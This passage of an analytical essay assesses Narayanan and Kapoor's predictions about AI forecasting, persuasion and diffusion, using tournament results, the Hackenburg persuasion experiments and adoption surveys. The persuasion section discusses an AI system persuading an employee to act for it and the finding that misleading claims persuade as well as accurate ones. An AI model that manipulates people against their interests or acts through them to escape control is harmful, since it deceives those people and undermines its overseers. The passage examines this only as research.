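Metaculus compares the teams with a logarithmic score. If an event happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* is the probability the bot team gave it and *h* is the probability the human team gave it. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the humans did better. If every question were yes-or-no, an average of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the humans did, and an average of −1.25 would mean about 1% less. The figures below come from Metaculus and, for the summer, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

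| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

The bots have almost caught up with the Pros but have not yet beaten them, and neither 2026 result is precise enough to show who is better. In the spring the observed gap was 1.25 points, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. With the same spread, it would take more than 800 questions to reduce the margin of error to the size of that gap. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots trailed on yes-or-no questions and led on numerical ones, though Metaculus warns against reading much into such small groups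 of questions. The questions also went well beyond geopolitics, including Tesla's deliveries and the price of petrol.

Individual Pros have also done worse against the bots. Wilson reports that nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer. Strong bots are still a minority. When he combined all 274 summer entrants into one team, it scored −12.08.

The confidence interval shrank by more than half between mid-2025 and spring 2026, although the number of shared questions rose only from 93 to 99. This implies that the two teams' forecasts had become much more similar. Both teams may be getting close to the best possible forecasts, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or they may share sources and tools. According to Telling the Future, top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, so the human team may have had more than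 simple tools.

The prediction has held up on this evidence. Later results will be a harder test of the reason behind it, that trained people's forecasts are already close to the lowest achievable error. If that is right, the bots should level off at about the accuracy of trained people, but if people still have much room to improve, the bots should overtake them and keep improving. The change from spring to summer was too small to favour either outcome.

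### The Metaculus Cup

In September 2026, an AI system won the summer Metaculus Cup, an open, seasonal forecasting contest. The Hindustan Times reported that bots also took second and fifth place, and that no bot had won the cup before. Humans had taken the top two places in the spring. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning the summer cup at 15%, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

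The Cup win shows that AI can compete with strong individuals, but it is little evidence about trained teams, because the Cup's human entrants compete as individuals. Hundreds of people and bots enter, and the humans are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. Alexander found that only two humans and two bots from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer. The scoring also rewards entrants whose forecasts stay close to the truth for longest, which may favour a bot that can update at any hour.

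Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot. He says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. His bot was also leading a separate Metaculus competition for AI systems, so its success may not have been just luck.

AI forecasters have a clearer advantage in cost and volume than in accuracy. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch produces one in about ten minutes for a few dollars. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander thinks such profits come partly from a bot's ability to search hundreds of markets a week for mistaken prices, when a person may need hours for each. A system can make money that way without being more accurate than a good human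 team on any single question. These profits therefore don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about accuracy, but they do show that speed can be valuable in forecasting.

In another post, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Cup. It is reasonable to conclude from the evidence that they equal top humans, but saying they beat a trained team goes too far, since the Pros were still marginally ahead in the summer tournament.

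He also listed kinds of forecasts for which AI's ability is less certain. One is the conditional forecast, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on such questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there still thought the systems trailed top superforecasters.

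Long-range forecasts are even harder to assess, because researchers have to wait longer for the outcomes. The Cup covers only about the next four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, believes that human judgement still has an advantage in forecasts that span years, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

Alexander says top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. This may mean that even the best forecasts on this subject could be much more accurate. But some experts told him that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so the many misses may amount to one large mistake.

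## Can AI persuade people better than skilled humans?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". As with their forecasting prediction, they think people already perform close to the best level possible. They don't say what sets that limit, but the obvious candidate is the listener, who has good reason to refuse a harmful request however well someone words it.

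The prediction matters for safety as well as for elections. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the worry that an AI system unable to act in the world on its own could persuade people to act for it. It also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will be much easier to control if such fears are unfounded.

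### The condition about self-interest

Narayanan and Kapoor say that researchers often underrate the self-interest condition. Their example is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which tested how well language models persuade people. In some of its tests, the subjects had nothing to lose, because the researchers only asked them at the end whether they believed a claim. Others had a small cost, such as donating a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such tests don't necessarily show whether AI could persuade someone to carry out a dangerous task. They acknowledge that the paper contains a similar warning, but say readers typically ignore it.

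It makes sense to distinguish changing people's opinions from getting them to do something risky, because skill at the first may not carry over to the second. Someone who agrees with a stranger about the pension age loses nothing by it, but a clerk who wires her firm's money to an unknown account could lose her job, so she has a reason to be suspicious.

But the condition also excludes much of the persuasion people worry about. A voter who changes her mind about immigration has not clearly acted against her own interest. AI could therefore swing elections without proving the prediction wrong.

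### Alexander's village

Alexander's reply, a few sentences in the AI Futures Project essay, applies his argument about long-tailed talent to persuasion. He asks whether someone who had seen only their native village could have predicted people as charismatic as Ronald Reagan or Steve Jobs. He thinks we can't infer much about the limits of persuasion from the most persuasive person anyone has met so far.

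As with forecasting, the objection is fair, but it doesn't show that anyone could be much more persuasive than the best humans, or that AI will be. Alexander also quotes the self-interest condition without discussing it, and his examples don't meet it. Most people who bought an Apple computer or voted for Reagan thought they were getting something they wanted. Fraudsters who talk people out of their savings would have been a better example, because they show that some humans can persuade at least some victims to act against their own interests. Experiments would be needed to find out whether AI could do this more often.

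### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the main new evidence. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, released the paper in June and revised it in November. It covers four experiments with 18,978 text conversations, involving 6,923 targets of persuasion and 295 human persuaders.

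In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. They then chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. Participants were randomly assigned a human or an AI persuader and were not told which they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. A persuader's effect is the difference in final ratings between the persuader's group and the control group, adjusted for participants' initial ratings.

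The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance. They also had hours of structured live practice and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

AI moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments and was reliably more persuasive than every group of humans. The debaters then received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past conversations and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The best result among the coached debaters was still 4.0 points below AI's. The 19 canvassers in the third experiment had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They moved opinion by 6.9 points, and AI's effect was 5.9 points larger, nearly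 twice theirs.

AI's advantage held on all ten issues. It was larger among people who initially agreed less with the position, at 8.7 points for those a quarter of the way up the range of starting views and 3.7 points for those three quarters of the way up. Part of that difference may be because people who already agree have little room to move.

### An advantage in speed

Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's advantage to how much it can write. When they limited one version of the AI to human reply speed and message length, the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and coached debaters could match it. Across the groups of humans and versions of AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and humans.

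The slowed-down AI is good evidence that speed and length matter, because the researchers changed them deliberately. The evidence that facts make the AI persuasive is weaker, because the extra messages also contained more of everything else and left people less time to think of objections.

This finding is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who treat chess as an exception because speed decides it. They say they might make an allowance for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience in persuasion, and they could include slow typing among these. The tie also suggests that coached experts choose their arguments about as well as AI does. But campaigns and fraudsters have no reason to slow an AI down to human speed, so the advantage it gains from writing faster still matters.

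Narayanan and Kapoor could put more emphasis on the fact that each human worked alone. Their forecasting prediction applies especially to teams with simple tools, and they make "the same prediction" for persuasion. Three debaters who divided up the typing and shared a file of prepared facts might close much of the gap with the AI, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test such a team.

### A pound for Save the Children

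In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. AI competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

In the June version of the paper, AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. The canvassers' 95% confidence interval ran from zero to 12.8 pence, so their effect was barely distinguishable from zero. In the revised version, AI's effect was more than three times the canvassers'. AI increased both the share of people who gave and the size of the average gift.

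The result extends the evidence from opinions to behaviour, which was not guaranteed. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, in earlier research, AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information did less to move people to political action.

The donation test is a weak answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, though. Participants could lose at most £1, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already called a £20 bonus a small cost. Many people also want to help children, and a canvasser or an AI may only have given them a reason to do so.

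The random assignment does isolate money that people would otherwise have kept, and giving up money is a cost. But the prediction is ambiguous about what counts as self-interest. If the satisfaction of giving counts as a benefit, almost any free choice can pass for self-interest, and no experiment could refute the prediction. If only money counts, AI has already refuted it, though the sums were pennies. Narayanan and Kapoor's remark about voluntary giving suggests they would not count the donations as acts against self-interest, but they never define the term.

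### From paid participants to the public

When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk substantially but was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Politeness towards researchers can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months.

Earlier experiments on voters showed a similar decline. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. Those participants knew they were talking to AI. In Canada and Poland, roughly one in ten participants changed the party or candidate they said they would vote for, but David Rand, a senior author of the research, cautioned that saying how you will vote is not the same as voting that way.

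Commentators disagree about how much the 2026 results matter outside a study. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that people will have to choose what to do with the technology. Tadepalli accepts that AI is superhuman at persuasion "on paper" but says this has not carried over to the real world, because an AI can't make anyone listen. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means that AI persuades by drowning people rather than by understanding them, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk to an AI about politics, which supports Tadepalli's view.

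At that rate, a campaign that approached a million people would get about 9,000 conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a message's reach often matters more than its persuasiveness. Their participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and people who would never agree to such a conversation may respond differently. The researchers add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the humans they tested, as might someone the participant already knows, such as a friend or doctor. They also tested only typed conversation, and humans may be more persuasive face to face.

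The difficulty of getting people to listen protects voters more than it protects organisations that use AI, because an employee who works with an AI system all day is already listening to it. In the scenario that worries Altman and others, the system might need to persuade only one such employee.

### What a decisive test would need

Narayanan and Kapoor published the self-interest condition in April 2025, more than a year before the new results, so they did not add it to explain those results away. They do not appear to have responded to the study. On the most natural reading of their prediction, the study does not refute it, because three of the experiments measured opinions and the fourth put at most £1 at stake.

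The reason behind the prediction has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor presented persuasion as an area where people are already close to the limit, yet the canvassers achieved about half of what AI did. They could still argue that people are close to the limit when the listener has something to lose, since a wary listener will check claims and look for reasons to refuse. This is plausible but narrower than the claim in their essay.

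A better test would fix the cost to participants before the conversation, so that nobody could redefine self-interest afterwards. For instance, researchers could give each participant £50 and let them swap it for £10, with nobody receiving the difference. AI and professional salespeople, who could work in teams, would try to talk participants into the swap, and the researchers would refund any losses at the end. If the professionals persuaded 10% of people and AI persuaded 15%, the study would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if persuaders differed much in skill.

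The researchers would also have to decide whether persuaders may lie. An honest persuader could say little in favour of the swap, but a dishonest one could claim that the £10 option secretly pays more. A participant who believed this would harm her own interests while thinking she was serving them. Most fraud works this way, and the November version of Hackenburg and colleagues' paper gives some reason for concern, because inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

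An earlier experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues cite comes closer to this than the donation test does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an older Anthropic model) and human persuaders tried to steer quiz takers towards right or wrong answers, and the quiz takers' earnings depended on their choices. The model was more persuasive than the humans in both directions. The humans had a financial incentive but no special training, so this experiment doesn't settle the prediction either.

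Workplace security is a more realistic setting. Companies already hire specialists who try to trick staff into revealing passwords or breaking rules, and a company could compare AI with those specialists under the same safeguards. Such a test would be close to the dangerous tasks that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. But no ethics committee would let researchers cause real harm, and participants who know that may trust the researchers enough to comply with requests they would refuse from a stranger.

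## How fast is AI spreading among doctors, lawyers, programmers and firms?

The disputes over forecasting and persuasion are about what AI can do, but Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument depends more on how quickly people use what it can already do. Researchers can measure that today, but the measurements have not brought the two sides closer. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the debate over the speed of diffusion "surreal" because each side seems to grow more certain as more evidence comes out.

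### Risk scores and a failed sepsis alert

Narayanan and Kapoor's first evidence for slow diffusion concerns software that predicts what individual people will do, so that an institution can decide how to treat them. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses, such as predicting crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, usually a regression on a few hand-picked variables. Developers rarely used more complex machine learning, and the list included no use of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They conclude in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that practice in this area lags decades behind invention. They see safety as a major reason, since it is harder to anticipate how a complex model will fail.

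"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a tool from Epic, which makes hospital records software, that was meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This input predicts sepsis very well in old records, because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. But it doesn't help on a ward, where a warning is useful only before the doctor has noticed the problem.

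For work where mistakes matter less, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of hours at each end of the range. This amounts to assuming that people get 25% more done in an hour with AI.

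The survey also compared generative AI with the personal computer. Generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas the PC reached 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this ignores how many hours people spent using each, and that a PC was expensive while a chatbot costs little or nothing. Depending on the measure, they say, generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC. Their point about hours is good, but the one about price is weaker. A low price helps explain why AI spread quickly and doesn't make the spread any slower, though it does mean that trying a chatbot takes less commitment than buying a computer did.

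### The boldest adopters

Alexander replies in the AI Futures Project essay that his opponents look only at the most conservative users, although the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire experts to install it, and train its staff. A doctor who wants a language model's opinion just types a question. Because the models are general and somewhat like a human assistant, people can use them at work without their employer's help, and often against its policy. He thinks risk scores and sepsis alerts dominated the earlier debate only because the AI of the time had few other uses.

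This explains well why the two sides' evidence conflicts. Institutions can be slow to let software make decisions about people, while the people who work in them are quick to consult it. But the boldest users push everyone else to adopt AI faster only where they can take business or power from them. A software firm that ships products sooner puts pressure on its rivals, while a hospital that adopts AI early puts much less pressure on a hospital in another city. Alexander himself expects some laggards to resist for as long as they can, and he expects more barriers in industries that would have to build robots and refit factories.

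### Doctors

Alexander supports his case with the figure that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. It comes from a 2024 poll by the trade publication Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for physicians. The poll covered 107 doctors, according to epocrates' *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (2024). The American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024) adds that only doctors who already used general-purpose language models could take part. The 76% is therefore a share of existing users and doesn't measure how common such use is among all doctors. Alexander, who practises in the San Francisco Bay Area, says the number feels right, and it may be accurate for his colleagues.

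A larger survey from the same year gives a much lower figure. In February 2024 researchers questioned 1,006 British general practitioners, chosen at random from the members of a professional website. The Star's *Concern over doctors using AI without proper guidance* (2024) reports that 20% had used generative AI in their clinical practice. According to BMJ Group's *Doctors and medical trainees need to be fully informed*, they had done so without formal guidance or clear policies at work. This supports Alexander's claim that the tools bypass institutions. Verasight's 2025 *Physicians Survey* of 840 doctors in the United States found that 54% did not use AI in their practice and 21% used it to support clinical decisions.

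Narayanan and Kapoor rely on surveys by the American Medical Association (AMA). They note that a doctor who "uses AI" may only be having dictated notes transcribed. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, they write, rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Henry (2025), in *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*, lists this use as "assistive diagnosis", which need not involve a chatbot. The AMA surveyed 1,000 to 1,200 doctors each year, so a one-point change is well within sampling error and is only weak evidence of whether use was rising or flat.

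The next round of the survey, from early 2026, shows faster change. AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that the share of doctors using AI for assistive diagnosis had risen to 17%, a jump too large to be sampling error alone. The share using it to summarise medical research and standards of care had tripled, from 13% to 39%. This use is harder to dismiss as mundane, because a doctor who follows an AI summary of the recommended treatment has let AI influence a clinical decision. Narayanan and Kapoor could still reasonably say that the doctor makes the decision and remains liable for it.

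The AMA's headline "use rate" of 81% is less reliable because it includes the 9% of physicians who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). The share who had built at least one use of AI into their practice was 72%, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023.

Many doctors also prefer a product made for medicine. Fierce Healthcare's *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption* reports that 45% of the doctors surveyed named OpenEvidence, which answers questions from the medical literature, and 16% named ChatGPT. OpenEvidence itself estimates that 40% of American doctors use it every day. So Alexander seems right that doctors don't wait for their hospitals, but many needed more than a general-purpose model. Someone had to build the application first, as Narayanan and Kapoor's chain from methods to diffusion predicts. Doctors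 are also more cautious about tools they find themselves. In the AMA survey, 71% were concerned about patient privacy with tools their institution had not provided, compared with 42% for tools it had.

### Lawyers and programmers

Alexander's figure for lawyers, a jump from 19% to 79% in one year, comes from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms. LawNext's *AI adoption by legal professionals jumps from 19% to 79%* (2024) reports that only 8% had adopted AI universally and 17% widely, while 21% had adopted it partially and 34% minimally. Most of the profession had therefore at least tried AI by 2024, and about a quarter relied on it heavily.

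Clio's next report casts doubt on the earlier figure that 79% of legal professionals used AI. Law Times' *AI adoption in mid-size law firms surges fivefold, integration still lags* (2025) reports that use among firms with 20 or more employees rose from 19% to 93% in a year. That 19% is hard to reconcile with the 79% for the same year unless the two surveys counted different things. More than half of the mid-sized firms now used AI widely or universally. Among smaller firms, 72% used it, but only one in ten did so extensively.

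Alexander's better evidence of risky use is that some lawyers have had to admit citing cases their AI invented. These admissions show that at least some professionals use AI in serious work without checking it. We can't tell from them how many do, because we don't hear about the lawyers who checked.

Alexander cites a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 62% said they already used AI for coding and another 14% planned to soon. That 62% figure doesn't separate programmers who use AI all day from those who try it once a month. He also cites company claims, such as a million daily users for the coding tool Cursor and Microsoft's statement that AI writes 30% of its code. These figures suggest that his case is strongest for programming, but they come from firms with products to sell.

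In a footnote, he mentions a study that found AI made programmers *less* productive. He argues that if a tool with negative value spreads this fast, a useful one will spread faster. That is plausible, but he also concedes much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about adoption figures, since many people can adopt a tool before it benefits them.

### Governments and armies

The *AI 2027* scenario depends little on how fast most of these professions adopt AI. Alexander says it depends on adoption by AI companies, which use their systems to speed up their own research, and by the government and the military.

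AI use in government could create another feedback loop. If politicians and their staff rely on AI for advice, it can influence the rules that govern it, including the regulations that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow its spread. A few hundred people could be enough for this, so it would barely show up in national averages. Alexander cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. But that figure doesn't separate the staff who draft laws from clerks who use AI to tidy up emails and have no influence over regulation.

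Alexander also mentions a claim that AI helped set the tariffs President Trump announced in April 2025. The evidence is that four popular AI models recommended the same kind of calculation when people asked them how to set tariffs. The government denied using AI but would not say who had done the calculation. The claim is unproven, because a method that four models independently suggest is probably fairly obvious, and an official could have arrived at it without AI. Alexander falls back on saying that nobody finds the story very implausible, which may be true but is not evidence that it happened.

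The military matters to Alexander mainly because countries compete with each other. The best American AI comes from civilian companies such as OpenAI and Google, so he expects military needs to deter the government from restraining them. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. *AI 2027* had placed the equivalent step in late 2026, though the contracts show only that the department plans to use AI, not that it is already doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so the contracts cannot contradict their predictions, and their account of slow diffusion does not address Alexander's argument about the military.

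### Deployment is not diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply to such figures is that "deployment is not diffusion". Measuring diffusion requires finding out how many people use a capability, for how long and for what.

They give the example of OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Hundreds of millions of people had access to these better models, but after almost a year, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

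With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced a switch that chooses the model automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the use of thinking models then rose dramatically. Users didn't need years to change their habits once the product made the choice for them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that products matter as much as models, but it also shows that a company can sometimes remove a barrier to diffusion with a single release. The barriers that remain would be those a software update can't remove, such as a law or the way a hospital divides its work.

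Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than earlier products. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until users' friends join, and with Spotify, which was invitation-only at first. Two months is also too short for anyone to reorganise their work. By their account, ChatGPT had only about 200 million users a year later. One reader of Alexander's essay added that such charts should count users as a share of the population, since any product can reach more people today than a century ago.

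Alexander disputes that time is the right measure. He says the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon matters a great deal. And if an official did ask a chatbot for tariff rates, one session was enough to affect world trade. He is right that a short consultation can have large effects, but measuring those effects would require counting the important decisions that AI has changed, and no survey does that.

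### Counting firms

Estimates of the share of firms that used AI in 2026 range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mostly because the surveys used different questions and covered different firms.

The US Census Bureau has the most representative sample. Every two weeks it asks 200,000 businesses, out of a total of 1.2 million, about their use of AI in the previous two weeks (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about any business function, so the older figures are not comparable with the newer ones. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), by the hospital consultant Kent Applied, tracks answers to the broader question.

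The financial technology company Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it paid for any AI product that month. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses Ramp's data. The consultancy McKinsey asked 1,719 people in 97 countries whether their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) notes that 36% of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, where regular use by one department is enough for a yes. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had been through the bank's training programme for small businesses.

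| What counts as adoption | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firm used AI in the past two weeks (Census) | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (September–October 2026) | Kent Applied |
| US firm paid for AI that month (Ramp) | about 40% (2025) | 55.9% (September 2026) | Benaich for the latest figure |
| Organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function (McKinsey) | – | nearly 90% (May–June 2026) | Benaich |
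| Small business uses AI (Goldman Sachs) | 56% (2024) | 86% (August 2026) | The Tribune |
| Small business has fully integrated AI into its core operations (Goldman Sachs) | – | 15% (August 2026) | The Tribune |

Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. In the Census data that Willison charts, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

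Evidence from late 2025 suggested that AI adoption had stalled, but the newer Census and Ramp figures show that the stall did not last. At the time, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that the share of Americans working at firms that used AI had slipped to 11% on the old Census question. Stanford economist Jon Hartley and his colleagues found that the share of Americans who used generative AI at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September. Ramp's figure had levelled off at about 40%.

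The Census figure rose by 7.3 points in a little under eleven months. If it kept rising by the same number of points, 80% of firms would use AI in about seven years, or in about three if it kept growing by the same proportion. Either would be quicker than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect for a full transformation, but they never claimed that the stage measured by the Census would take that long, since a firm can answer yes after one employee has used a chatbot once.

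### Hours, output and revenue

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they would trust measures of adoption that show how intensively people use AI, whether it assists workers or replaces them, and whether the stakes are high.

Evidence on how intensively people use AI is mixed. A tracker by the economist Alex Bick and his colleagues, cited by Mint, found that 12.1% of working-age adults used generative AI at work every day in August 2024 and 12.6% a year later, almost no change in a year of rapid technical progress. In February 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published a survey of about 6,000 executives in four countries. *High hopes* (Klement, 2026) reports that the survey found 69% of firms used AI, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, that average is for the executives' own use, which had grown by about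 half in less than a year. An hour and a half is just under 4% of a 40-hour week, and executives may not be typical of their staff.

AI still mostly assists workers. According to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Census working paper, 66% of the firms that used AI used it to augment tasks, and only 2% reported job cuts because of it. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of the owners who used AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce. High-stakes use is harder to measure. One of the few figures that track it over time is the share of doctors using AI for assistive diagnosis, which rose from 12% to 17% in the AMA's surveys.

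AI has had only small effects on productivity so far. The executives in the NBER survey estimated a gain of about 0.3% over three years, and 89% of firms reported no effect. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor say such gains are small because AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier technology has already made efficient, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place.

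A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose coding takes up a share *c* of the work behind a software release, and AI makes it *s* times faster while everything else takes as long as before. Output is then multiplied by

1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/*s*).

If, for illustration, coding is 40% of the work and AI makes it three times faster, output rises by only 36%. Even infinitely fast coding would raise output by at most 67%, because people would still have to design, test and approve the software. This calculation holds only if AI never learns to do the other 60% of the work, and Alexander expects that it will.

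Alexander suggests that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to its users is what they will pay for it, which he says is also growing quickly by historical standards. Mint put AI revenue at about $50 billion a year in late 2025. It also cites a JPMorgan Chase estimate that AI would have to bring in about $650 billion a year, thirteen times as much, to justify what technology companies plan to spend on it by 2030.

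Narayanan and Kapoor could accept revenue as a partial measure of how intensively people use AI, because heavy users generally pay more than people who try a chatbot once. They would still ask what customers get for their money. Revenue also can't show how widely AI has spread, since the same sum could come from many firms that use it a little or from a few that use it constantly, which would be enough for Alexander's argument.

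## Does slow real-world learning limit what AI can do? The case of self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many fields slow adoption also slows the growth of AI's abilities, because an AI system can't learn the whole job in the laboratory and has to learn part of it by doing it. Their main example is the self-driving car.

The Princeton essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The cars improve in a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions and the driving produces better data for improving the software. AlphaZero surpassed every human within hours, but the cars took more than two decades because a mistake in traffic can kill someone, so developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed. Real streets also produce failures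 that nobody thinks to simulate. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, gives the example of driverless Waymo taxis that crowded into a parking lot and honked at one another in the middle of the night.

A rough formula shows why self-driving cars learned more slowly than AlphaZero. If a learner needs *N* trials to master a skill, can run *k* of them at once, and waits a time *t* for each result, learning takes about (*N*/*k*) × *t*, and never less than *t*. AlphaZero needed many games, but it could play many at once and finish each one quickly. For self-driving cars, safety concerns limited the number of trials that could run at once, so *k* stayed small for years.

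Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to work where mistakes are unlikely to kill anyone. Firms have unwritten knowledge and may not want to share their data with an AI company, so an AI system may have to learn the same job again at each firm. Testing an economic policy means trying it on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should not let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote that learning from the internet is over and that AI now "needs to learn by doing".

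### Twenty hours at the wheel

Alexander replies in the AI Futures Project essay that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. Driving therefore can't inherently take decades to learn. He suspects AI takes so long because of its poor data efficiency, meaning it needs far more experience than a person to reach the same skill. He expects data efficiency to improve as AI gets more computing power and better algorithms and contributes more to its own development. As with forecasting, he sees no reason for the improvement to stop at the human level.

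Alexander treats social science the same way. Some people advance the field by reading history and talking to others, and only a few run formal experiments. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and he asks how data-efficient it would have to become to learn something useful from them.

He thinks the argument about decade-long feedback loops assumes that AI will never learn from data more efficiently than it does now, or at least never more efficiently than people. That goes too far, because data efficiency reduces only *N*. A government that wants to know whether a new kind of nursery school raises adult earnings has to wait about twenty years for the children to grow up, however clever its analysts are. Conversations reveal what people did and how it turned out, but rarely what would have happened if they had done something else. Still, a better analyst could learn more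 from old records and so need fewer new experiments.

### What a teenager already knows

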